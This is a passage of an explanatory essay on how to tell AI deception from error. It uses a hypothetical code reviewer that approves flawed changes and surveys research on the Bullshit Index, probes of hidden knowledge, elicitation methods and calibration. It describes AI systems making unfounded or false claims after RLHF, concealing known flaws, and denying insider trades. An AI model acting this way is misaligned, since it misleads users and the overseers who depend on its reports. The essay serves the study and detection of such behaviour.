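On Skyrms's definition, the predator's flash is still misleading once mimicry is established, because it raises the probability of a mate from 0.20 to 0.67 when no mate is there. Fallis and Lewis disagree in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. They describe a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. If you lift one cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the others rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, but nobody has misled you. Likewise, once mimicry is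 established, the flash rules out the possibility that neither a mate nor a predator is there, but a mate is still twice as likely as a predator. Fallis and Lewis accept the odd consequence that the predator's flash stops being deceptive when mimicry is established.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, offers a test that avoids this result. Some uses of a signal help sustain it, but a use is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. Suppose mating is worth 1 to the male and being eaten is worth −1.5. When a third of flashes come from predators, responding is worth 2/3 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/6 on average, so males keep responding. If half came from predators, responding would be worth 1/2 − 1/2 × 1.5 = −1/4, and males would do better to ignore the flash. The predator's use is therefore deceptive even when mimicry is established.

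### Indifference to truth

A speaker who doesn't care what is true can also mislead people. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his essay *On Bullshit*, in which he explains that lies misrepresent the facts and the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do. For example, a dealer who hasn't looked at a car's papers might say that it has had one careful owner. The statement may be true, but he is only trying to sell the car while seeming to report a fact.

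Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguished soft bullshit, where the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, from hard bullshit, where there is also an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Soft bullshit requires no intention, so the label can apply to a chatbot even if it has no mind.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number, the Bullshit Index (BI):

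BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

For each statement, the researchers record the probability p that the model gives to its being true, and whether the model claims it is true or false. The average p is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of claims that are "true". These four values give r, the correlation between what the model believes and what it claims.

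Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it claims that the two likely statements are true and the two unlikely ones are false, then μ₁ − μ₀ = 0.8, σ = 0.4 and q = 0.5, so r = 1 and the index is 0. If it reverses every claim, r = −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it claims that one statement from each pair is true and the other is false, r = 0 and the index is 1.

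The index therefore requires a measure of the model's belief. Liang and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question and use the probability of its answer. In a critique of a different experiment, Shkolnikov warns that a follow-up question changes the model's state, so the answer may not show what the model believed earlier.

The index also cannot be used when the model has no belief to measure. If nothing the model has read distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, it may give them all the same probability, which makes σ 0 and the index undefined. The index is also undefined for a model that makes the same claim every time, as the code reviewer did in its 1,000 approvals.

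Liang and colleagues used an AI shopping assistant to study how RLHF affects indifference to the truth. Customers wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and compared its claims before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
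|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. That fits the cases where the assistant knew that the product lacked the feature. But unfounded claims rose even more when it had no information about the feature. A detector looking for a concealed belief that the feature was missing might find nothing there, because the most the assistant could have known was that it had no grounds for its claim.

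### Falsehoods a model should have avoided

*Truthful AI* proposes judging AI systems by their negligent falsehoods. A falsehood is negligent if the statement was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds.

Evaluators could judge negligence by putting other AI systems built for similar purposes in the same situation. Suppose an AI that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. If nearly every comparable system would have said something closer to the truth, or "I don't know", the claim was negligent. The evaluators would ignore how capable this particular system is, because otherwise a company could excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak one. They would consider what information the system could easily get, and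 could hold its developer or owner responsible for failing to supply information it should have had.

Under this standard, the code reviewer's approvals of the 10 known flaws are negligent, and so are its approvals of the 10 derivable flaws if comparable reviewers would have found them. The reviewer could not have recognised the 20 absent flaws without the server's settings, which its owner may be at fault for not supplying. A test for lies, by contrast, would treat the derivable and absent flaws alike.

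### Honesty or truthfulness as the standard

If the rule were that AI systems must be honest, evaluators would not have to settle what is true, but *Truthful AI* argues against relying on such a rule alone. It is difficult to check whether an arbitrary system is honest, and a developer could make it harder by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. A large network of AI systems may also have no single speaker to hold to the rule. A company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that other staff know is false, and one part of a network could likewise repeat something that other parts know is false.

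Another problem is what the paper calls strategic delusion. If training rewards a model both for being honest and for asserting a particular falsehood, the model can satisfy both by believing the falsehood. Developers could also induce such beliefs deliberately. For example, an AI hat seller that believes its hats block all ultraviolet light can recommend them sincerely, so a lie detector should not flag the recommendation.

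The drawback of a truthfulness standard is that someone must decide what is true. Evaluators will make mistakes, and political interests could take over the process and use it for censorship or propaganda. *Truthful AI* suggests concentrating on egregious falsehoods, keeping many rulings provisional and allowing any view that a system states tentatively enough. For example, an AI system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, only overconfident claims would count as negligent.

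These safeguards don't help when an AI system understands a subject better than its evaluators. The evaluators must then either penalise claims they can't verify, and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims and let it lie freely. An honest system would be most valuable here, because it would report what the evaluators can't check. Truthfulness standards are more useful where evaluators can find the answer and the system may not have it. If neither has the answer, honesty and truthfulness standards can both fail to prevent false claims.

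A ban on falsehoods also permits true statements that mislead. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues found that selective truths became the most harmful of the four kinds of bullshit they studied after RLHF, and that their estimated harm to users nearly doubled. *Truthful AI* suggests that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading, but this works only if the system can recognise when a third party would find it misleading.

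### Does every misleading error count as deception?

The main objection to definitions that leave out belief is that they turn every misleading error into deception. Suppose the engineers who use the code reviewer expect one submitted change in ten to have a serious flaw. Since 40 of the 1,000 approved changes are flawed, an approval should lower their estimate to 4%. That makes the estimate more accurate for the 960 sound changes and less accurate for the 40 flawed ones, whatever the reviewer knew. The engineers would also stop trusting the reviewer if false approvals became common enough, so all 40 would seem to be deceptive by Godfrey-Smith's test alone.

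The usual reply is that the effect must be systematic and benefit the sender. Fallis and Lewis explain how benefit can take the place of intention. If misleading others benefits the sender, a process such as natural selection reinforces it, so the others are not misled by accident.

Systematic error alone is not enough for deception, as an example from Shkolnikov shows. A system flips one coin to determine whether it will trade on insider information and another to determine whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This is not deception, because the second flip does not depend on whether the system has anything to hide, though someone who judged only by the outcome would call it that. Weighting the coins to make this combination more common would not make the second flip depend on the first.

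Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of falsehood to find out whether the advantage matters. A model that made the trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that didn't trade gains nothing by claiming it did. If a model favours the false denial but not the false confession, its preference probably depends on what the falsehood achieves.

Whether the sender benefits also depends on the baseline. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so the sender benefits on Skyrms's measure. But another signal, which misleads nobody, earns 12, and the misleading signal becomes rarer over time because it earns less than the average of 4.5. Many reinforcement learning methods similarly make an answer more likely when its reward is above average. An overseer therefore has to compare the reward for a false answer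 with the reward for the alternatives, including an admission of ignorance.

Suppose engineers trained the code reviewer by giving it one point for approving a change in which they found no fault, and half a point for saying that it couldn't tell. Approving a change with a flaw the engineers couldn't see earned the full point because they believed the approval. On a functional definition, such approvals are deceptive even if the reviewer had no information about the flaw. The shopping assistant's unfounded claims are probably deceptive for the same reason.

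Now suppose the company waited a year to see how each change performed, and gave no points for approving a flawed one. The reviewer would still approve some flawed changes, because most changes that look sound are sound. But it would gain nothing from misleading the engineers about the flawed ones, so these approvals would be ordinary mistakes.

The misconception about knuckles falls between these cases. Training reinforced it only because it matched the training text, and would have done so even if no reader had ever believed it. It is deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition but not under Fallis and Lewis's, which requires the sender to benefit from misleading the receiver. The narrower definition answers the objection better because it excludes errors that training reinforced for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone.

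Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give three tests for telling deception from error. A deceptive signal recurs in similar situations, measurably changes what the receiver believes and does, and becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender. A made-up reference that happens to please one user fails these tests. But if developers train the model on that user's approval, it may learn to make up references regularly.

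None of these tests requires access to the model's beliefs. But Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires that the receiver's belief differ from the sender's. A model that sincerely shares a user's mistake would not meet this condition, so the definition still depends partly on what the model believes.

The reply to the objection succeeds if the model was rewarded because it misled people. Even then, the word "deception" does not imply that the model has a plan. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listeners are deceived, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy.

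### What the overseer should examine

The choice of definition determines which of the code reviewer's false approvals count against it, and what evidence the overseer needs.

| Standard | False approvals that count | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The 10 known flaws | The reviewer's internal states and its answers in other settings |
| Functional deception | Any of the 40, if misleading the engineers earned reward | Training rewards, and what the engineers came to believe |
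| Indifference to truth | Those the reviewer would have given whatever it believed | Its beliefs and claims, over many changes |
| Negligence | The known flaws, and derivable ones that comparable systems would catch | The files it could read, and how other systems perform |

An overseer using a functional definition can begin without access to the model, by asking the engineers how often they think an approved change has a serious flaw. If they say one in a thousand and the true figure is 40 in a thousand, the approvals may have misled them. The overseer would then need the training records to find out whether training rewarded the reviewer for misleading them. If it did, the company should change what it rewards.

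## How can one tell a concealed belief from a missing one?

Whatever the company calls the code reviewer's 40 false approvals, it needs to find out which flaws the reviewer had noticed, because the remedies differ. A reviewer that hides flaws has to become honest, whereas one that misses them needs more information or skill.

The simplest test is to ask about a change again in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK. If the reviewer then describes the flaw, it probably knew about it. If it repeats that the change is safe, it may be sincere or it may be lying consistently. In that case, an investigator has to look for other evidence, much of it inside the model.

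### When a probe and an output disagree

Researchers can measure the probability a language model assigns to a statement by asking the model and reading off the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", or by training a probe on its activations. The two methods often disagree, and the probe tends to be slightly more accurate. Some researchers concluded that models lie, on the grounds that they represent the truth internally but contradict it in their output.

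Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations. They cut each probability scale into thirds, so that they could see how confident the probe and the output were when they disagreed, and defined three kinds of disagreement:

- confabulation, where the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure
- "deception", where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right
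- heterogeneity, where the probe and the output do well on different questions.

A model that believes one thing and says another would produce a confident contradiction, but such a contradiction does not prove that the model is concealing a belief.

Many disagreements between a model's output and a probe involve no confidence. Suppose a model has almost no information about 100 statements, of which 45 are true. Its output gives each statement a probability of 0.55, and a probe gives each one 0.45. If researchers count anything above 0.5 as "true", the output and the probe disagree on all 100. The output is right 45 times and the probe 55 times.

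The probe is 10 points more accurate only because it better estimates how often statements of this kind are true. Neither number helps distinguish a true statement from a false one. Both fall in the middle third of the scale, so Liu and colleagues' scheme classifies both as uncertain, even though the model seems to contradict its own internal state every time.

The experiments used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small and now very old models. The probes beat the outputs by about 1 percentage point on yes-or-no questions from web searches, and by 3 to 5 points on science exam questions. On both sets, cases where only the output was right were nearly as common as cases where only the probe was right, and confident contradictions between the two were rare. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often they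 were right.

The third set consisted of factual claims written by crowdworkers. The models' outputs were right about half the time, which is chance, while the probes reached 64% and 71%. Confident contradictions were common only in this set, where the probe was also often confidently wrong. The researchers think better prompts would have changed these results substantially.

Two further results make lying a less likely explanation. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, a weighted average of probe and output was more accurate than the probe alone, so the output contained some information that the probe lacked. The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

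### Errors that look like recall

Even when a probe gives high-confidence results, it may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned about the subject. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training data. That association helps a model say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there.

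In one experiment, researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors *unassociated*, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model had learned nothing about.

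Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors at distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
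| Attention paid to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, in the last row, contain no information about the model, yet they identify unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own ignorance may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is.

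Associated errors also made up 29% of Llama's errors about the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about, compared with 16% of its errors overall. Training Llama to refuse questions was less effective for these errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

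The study covers short factual completions by two small models that did not reason first, but it still gives an investigator a reason to be careful with a clean result. If the code reviewer approves a flawed change because it closely resembles thousands of sound ones, its internal state may look the same as when it is right.

### Answers that a model has but does not give

An associated error leaves open whether the correct answer is also somewhere in the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed a test for this. They take one question, collect many possible answers, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

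K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer or that it calls the answer true when asked, or from a probe of its internal activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the model counts as having hidden knowledge.

One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and four other candidates are wrong, so pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B answers "BMW" with a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" with a probability of 0.012. Ranking the candidates by probability gets three of the eight pairs right, asking the model whether each candidate is correct gets five, and the probe gets all eight.

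The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses". If every score below 0.5 were read as "false", the model would seem to have rejected all six candidates. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this mistake. It also reduces the problem that Liu and colleagues found, because general uncertainty about a question tends to lower the scores of all its answers. A probe that judges single statements may succeed by detecting uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues add that knowing an answer is wrong does not imply knowing the right one.

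The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

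Nothing in these questions gave the models a reason to mislead anyone. A model can therefore fail to express what it knows without concealing it, and if a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, that does not show the model lied. Neutral questions help distinguish the two cases, because a lie told under pressure should disappear when the pressure does, but a failure like the one about the Volvo happens even without pressure.

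Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied a narrower question about the same gap by looking at the first token of the correct answer in cases where the model chose a different one. They counted the token as readable if its score in the model's middle layers was higher than those of a comparison set of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. They used three methods to read the layers. The logit lens applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer, the second method corrects the logit lens's known bias, and the third is a trained probe.

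Across eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the logit lens found the correct token in 23% to 42% of failures and the trained probe in 27% to 31%. A control probe trained to pick out randomly chosen answers found it in 10% to 15%, so the correct token is readable more often than chance. But all three readers found it in the same failure only 10% to 16% of the time, so which answers the model seems to have depends heavily on the reader. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as a belief.

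Their best evidence that a model has a fact comes from changing only the format of a question. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format led to the right answer and another did not. They copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The correct first token then ranked highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The model clearly has these facts, but the failing run may never have retrieved them.

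Much larger models have the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly most of the time.

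GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

So when a leading model gets an encyclopaedic fact wrong, it has probably stored the right answer. This doesn't apply to the code reviewer's 20 absent flaws, which depend on the settings of a particular server. A stored fact that a model fails to recall falls between known and derivable, because the model has it but doesn't show it in its answers or actions in the conversation.

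### Probes that work out the answer themselves

A probe can find one of the reviewer's derivable flaws by making the inference that the reviewer did not make, and even a very simple probe can do this. Suppose the reviewer has noted two facts separately. Let a be 1 if a function can return an empty result and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the new code assumes it cannot and 0 otherwise. A probe could then calculate

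a + b − 1.5,

which is positive only when both are 1. A more complex probe could carry out a longer inference. Either probe would be inferring the flaw from what the model read rather than eliciting a belief about it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the general point that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They proposed a check. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success on the control task comes from the probe memorising them. They define

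selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about the model.

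Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as the baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises their design because a word such as "love" always gets the same label in the control task, although it can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore doesn't resemble real language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation.

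A random-label control detects memorising, so it also wouldn't expose the probe that infers the answer by adding a and b. Random labels destroy the relationship this probe uses, so it would do badly on the control task and appear highly selective.

Researchers can design controls for more specific shortcuts that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of about 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

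To test whether an answer was inferred from the input rather than read from the model's activations, an investigator can give the same task to a reader that sees only the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, on methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. They used questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the describing model was right 64% of the time, whether it received the activations or only the original text. With Ministral, it was right 61% of the time with the activations and 68% with only the text.

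The activations often contained enough information to reconstruct the text, so the describing model could have recovered the question and answered it from its own knowledge. It often did so when Li and colleagues arranged for it to have knowledge that the other model lacked. The EleutherAI judge had the same weakness, because it caught lies by answering the questions itself.

The company could run this comparison on its code reviewer by training one classifier on the files and another on the reviewer's activations. If the file classifier finds just as many flaws, the activation classifier's success is not evidence that the reviewer had found them. If only the activation classifier succeeds, the reviewer has probably done at least some of the work of finding the flaws, though it may only have put the relevant facts in a form that is easy to combine.

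### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Passing these controls shows that information about a fact is in the activations, but not that it affects what the model does. One of Christiano and colleagues' criteria for knowledge is that the model benefits from tracking the fact. Researchers can test something close to this by altering that information in the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

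Ruscio and Thompson studied failures in which the right answer was readable in the model's activations. At the layer where it was most readable, they removed the direction that represents it. The right answer's final score then fell by 1.4 to 3.5 on the model's logarithmic scale, relative to the answer the model had chosen, which made it about 4 to 33 times less likely compared with that answer. Removing a random direction of the same size changed the score by less than 0.1. Later layers were therefore using the information, but not enough to select the right answer. The researchers treat these figures as provisional until they have rechecked some of their records.

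In an experiment in the opposite direction, Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes, and the right first token then won in 83% to 92% of failures. This is weak evidence that the model had nearly always known the answer, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the change, and the change also worked on failures where the answer was unreadable. Among failures that had started about equally far from success, it worked less often on the readable ones. Even with the right first token in place, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct.

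A lying model's statements won't match its belief, so an investigator testing for a concealed belief has to look for the belief's effects elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues did this when they checked that their model organisms acted on a belief in new tasks. If the code reviewer has noticed that a change removes an access check, it might include a test for that check when asked to write tests for the change. If it stops including that test once researchers suppress the feature that a probe found, that is good evidence that the feature carried the knowledge.

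### Probes with a third verdict

Most truth probes classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no belief about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third category. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if the knowledge gives its negation enough support, and *neither* if both fall short. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a statement with a probability of 0.9 is true and one with a probability of 0.1 is false. Statements with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 are both classified as *neither*, which removes the apparent contradiction between the probe and the output in the earlier example.

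The method trains three classifiers, one for each verdict, and combines their scores. It uses every word of a statement rather than only the last. It returns a set of verdicts that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains more than one verdict, the result is inconclusive.

To test the new probe, the researchers invented statements that no model could have learned anything about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Existing two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though they were allowed to abstain when their confidence was low. The new probe did better, including on topics absent from its training data.

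The directions in the activations that marked truth and falsehood were also not exact opposites, so a low truth score is not the same as a high falsehood score. An investigator who treats them as the same may mistake the model's ignorance for a belief that the statement is false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then shifted the activations along each probe's truth direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random one. Their probe had the largest effect, 0.439 on a standardised scale, and the simplest two-way probe had the smallest, 0.155. Another two-way probe reached 0.411 although it did poorly on new topics, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a general marker of truth.

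The study's main weakness is its invented names, because a probe could recognise a meaningless name without detecting that a belief is missing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their stand-ins for unknown facts need further validation. The reviewer's absent flaws would be a harder test, since the code looks familiar and only the server's settings are missing. The probe might also label an associated error "true", because the model recalls it the same way it recalls a fact.

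A middling score from any probe is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be too weak to detect the model's belief.

### What elicitation returns when there is no answer

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on questions that have no correct answer. These methods are meant for tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels. Some use no labels and search for a consistent way to divide statements into true and false. Others train on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

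The researchers mixed proposed solutions to school maths problems with political value judgements, such as whether the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. They applied the methods to Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. To measure this, let G be the scores on maths and P the scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

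relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The result approaches 100% if all the political claims get nearly the same score, close to the average for maths. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods did well on the maths questions alone, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method had a relative confidence below 60%. Even at 60%, the political scores would be about 82% as spread out as the maths scores, if the two averages are equal. Someone looking at the scores would therefore have had little warning that half of the questions had no answer.

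Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's activations along which the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Its training also rewards confident scores. Giving both 0.5 is consistent, and is the right response when there is nothing to know, but the training penalises it for lack of confidence.

One weakness of the measure is that it also falls when a method gives all the political claims similar scores that are far from the maths average, and contrast-consistent search partly separated the statements by dataset. To see what was possible, the researchers trained a probe with correct labels and a target of 0.5 for political claims, and it performed well. The activations therefore differ between political and maths claims, but the probe may simply have learned to recognise politics.

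Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. A political value judgement also differs from a fact the model lacks, because no information would settle the judgement. A question about an absent flaw in ordinary code should be harder for an elicitation method to identify as unanswerable, since it resembles the questions the model can answer.

A confident result can also reflect somebody else's opinion. In another experiment, the researchers added a line to each maths problem saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In real use, nobody would notice such a failure because nobody would have the correct labels.

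### Putting the evidence together

The table shows what each pattern of evidence suggests about a fact missing from a model's answer, and what else could explain that pattern.

| Pattern of evidence | Suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The model states the fact when asked neutrally and acts on it in other tasks | Known | The original prompt had changed what the model believed |
| A probe finds the fact, a reader of the input alone does not, and suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour | Known | The model holds only some of the facts needed, and uses them for something else |
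| The model finds the fact after reasoning for longer about the same material | Derivable | The model had stored the fact and was slow to recall it, or had been hiding it |
| A probe finds the fact, but so does a reader of the input alone | Derivable | The model had worked it out too |
| The model finds the fact only when someone supplies new information | Absent | The new information drew attention to something the model could have worked out |
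| The output is confident, but a three-verdict probe returns "neither" | Absent | The probe is too weak to read the belief |
| The right answer ranks first internally, but the model never gives it | Ambiguous | Stored but not recalled, or concealed |
| The output and the probe are both confident and wrong | Ambiguous | A sincere error, or a lie that the probe cannot read |
| No method finds any trace of the fact | Ambiguous | Absent, not yet worked out, or well hidden |

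Combining tests can settle some ambiguous cases. If the right answer ranks first internally but the model doesn't give it, an investigator can check whether this happens only when the model would gain by withholding it. A failure of recall should be just as common when the model has nothing to gain. The investigator has no such check when the output and the probe are both confidently wrong, because no available measurement indicates the right answer.

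The last row is the most troublesome. If no method finds a representation of the flaw in the reviewer's activations, the reviewer may have no information about the flaw, or it may know about it in a form that current probes can't detect. A more thorough search can reveal a belief, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

The overseer can often learn more from checking what information the reviewer had than from using a probe. If neither the files nor the training data could have contained the server's settings, the overseer can conclude that the reviewer didn't know about the flaw.

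## Can a model's uncertainty warn of an error it does not know about?

A model can sometimes report that it lacks information. The code reviewer might say that it can't tell how the server is configured, or give a lower probability that the change is safe. This requires less than revealing a hidden truth, because the model needs only some sign that it may be wrong, not the right answer.

### Calibration

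A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a weather forecaster. A forecaster passes the weakest test if the average forecast chance of rain equals the share of days on which it rains. Under a stricter test, proposed by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the same should hold for every other forecast.

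To measure calibration, researchers usually group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

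Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make it calibrated. This training penalises the model for giving a low probability to text that appears in the data. If the statements it rates as likely appear less often than its probabilities imply, lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should show little of this mismatch. Later training can undo the effect. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

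This kind of calibration is relative to the training text, which may be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's errors does not count as a hallucination.

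Even perfect calibration may give no useful warning. Imagine a less capable code reviewer that notices none of the 40 flaws and gives each of the 1,000 changes a 4% chance of a serious flaw. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because flawed and sound changes all get the same score.

Good calibration isn't evidence of honesty either. The original reviewer has noticed 10 of the flaws. If it concealed them by giving every change a 4% chance of a flaw, it would look just as well calibrated as the reviewer that noticed nothing.

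The Brier score can reveal the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability of a flaw and the outcome, where a flawed change counts as 1 and a sound one as 0. Lower scores are better. A reviewer that gave every change a 4% probability would score 0.0384, while one that gave the 10 known flaws 100% and every other change 3% would score 0.0291. Rewarding low Brier scores would therefore encourage the reviewer to disclose the flaws it knows about, if someone eventually finds out which changes were flawed.

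### Asking the same question again

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. Each answer on its own looks like something the model knows, but the disagreement between them suggests that it was guessing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector on this idea. They asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

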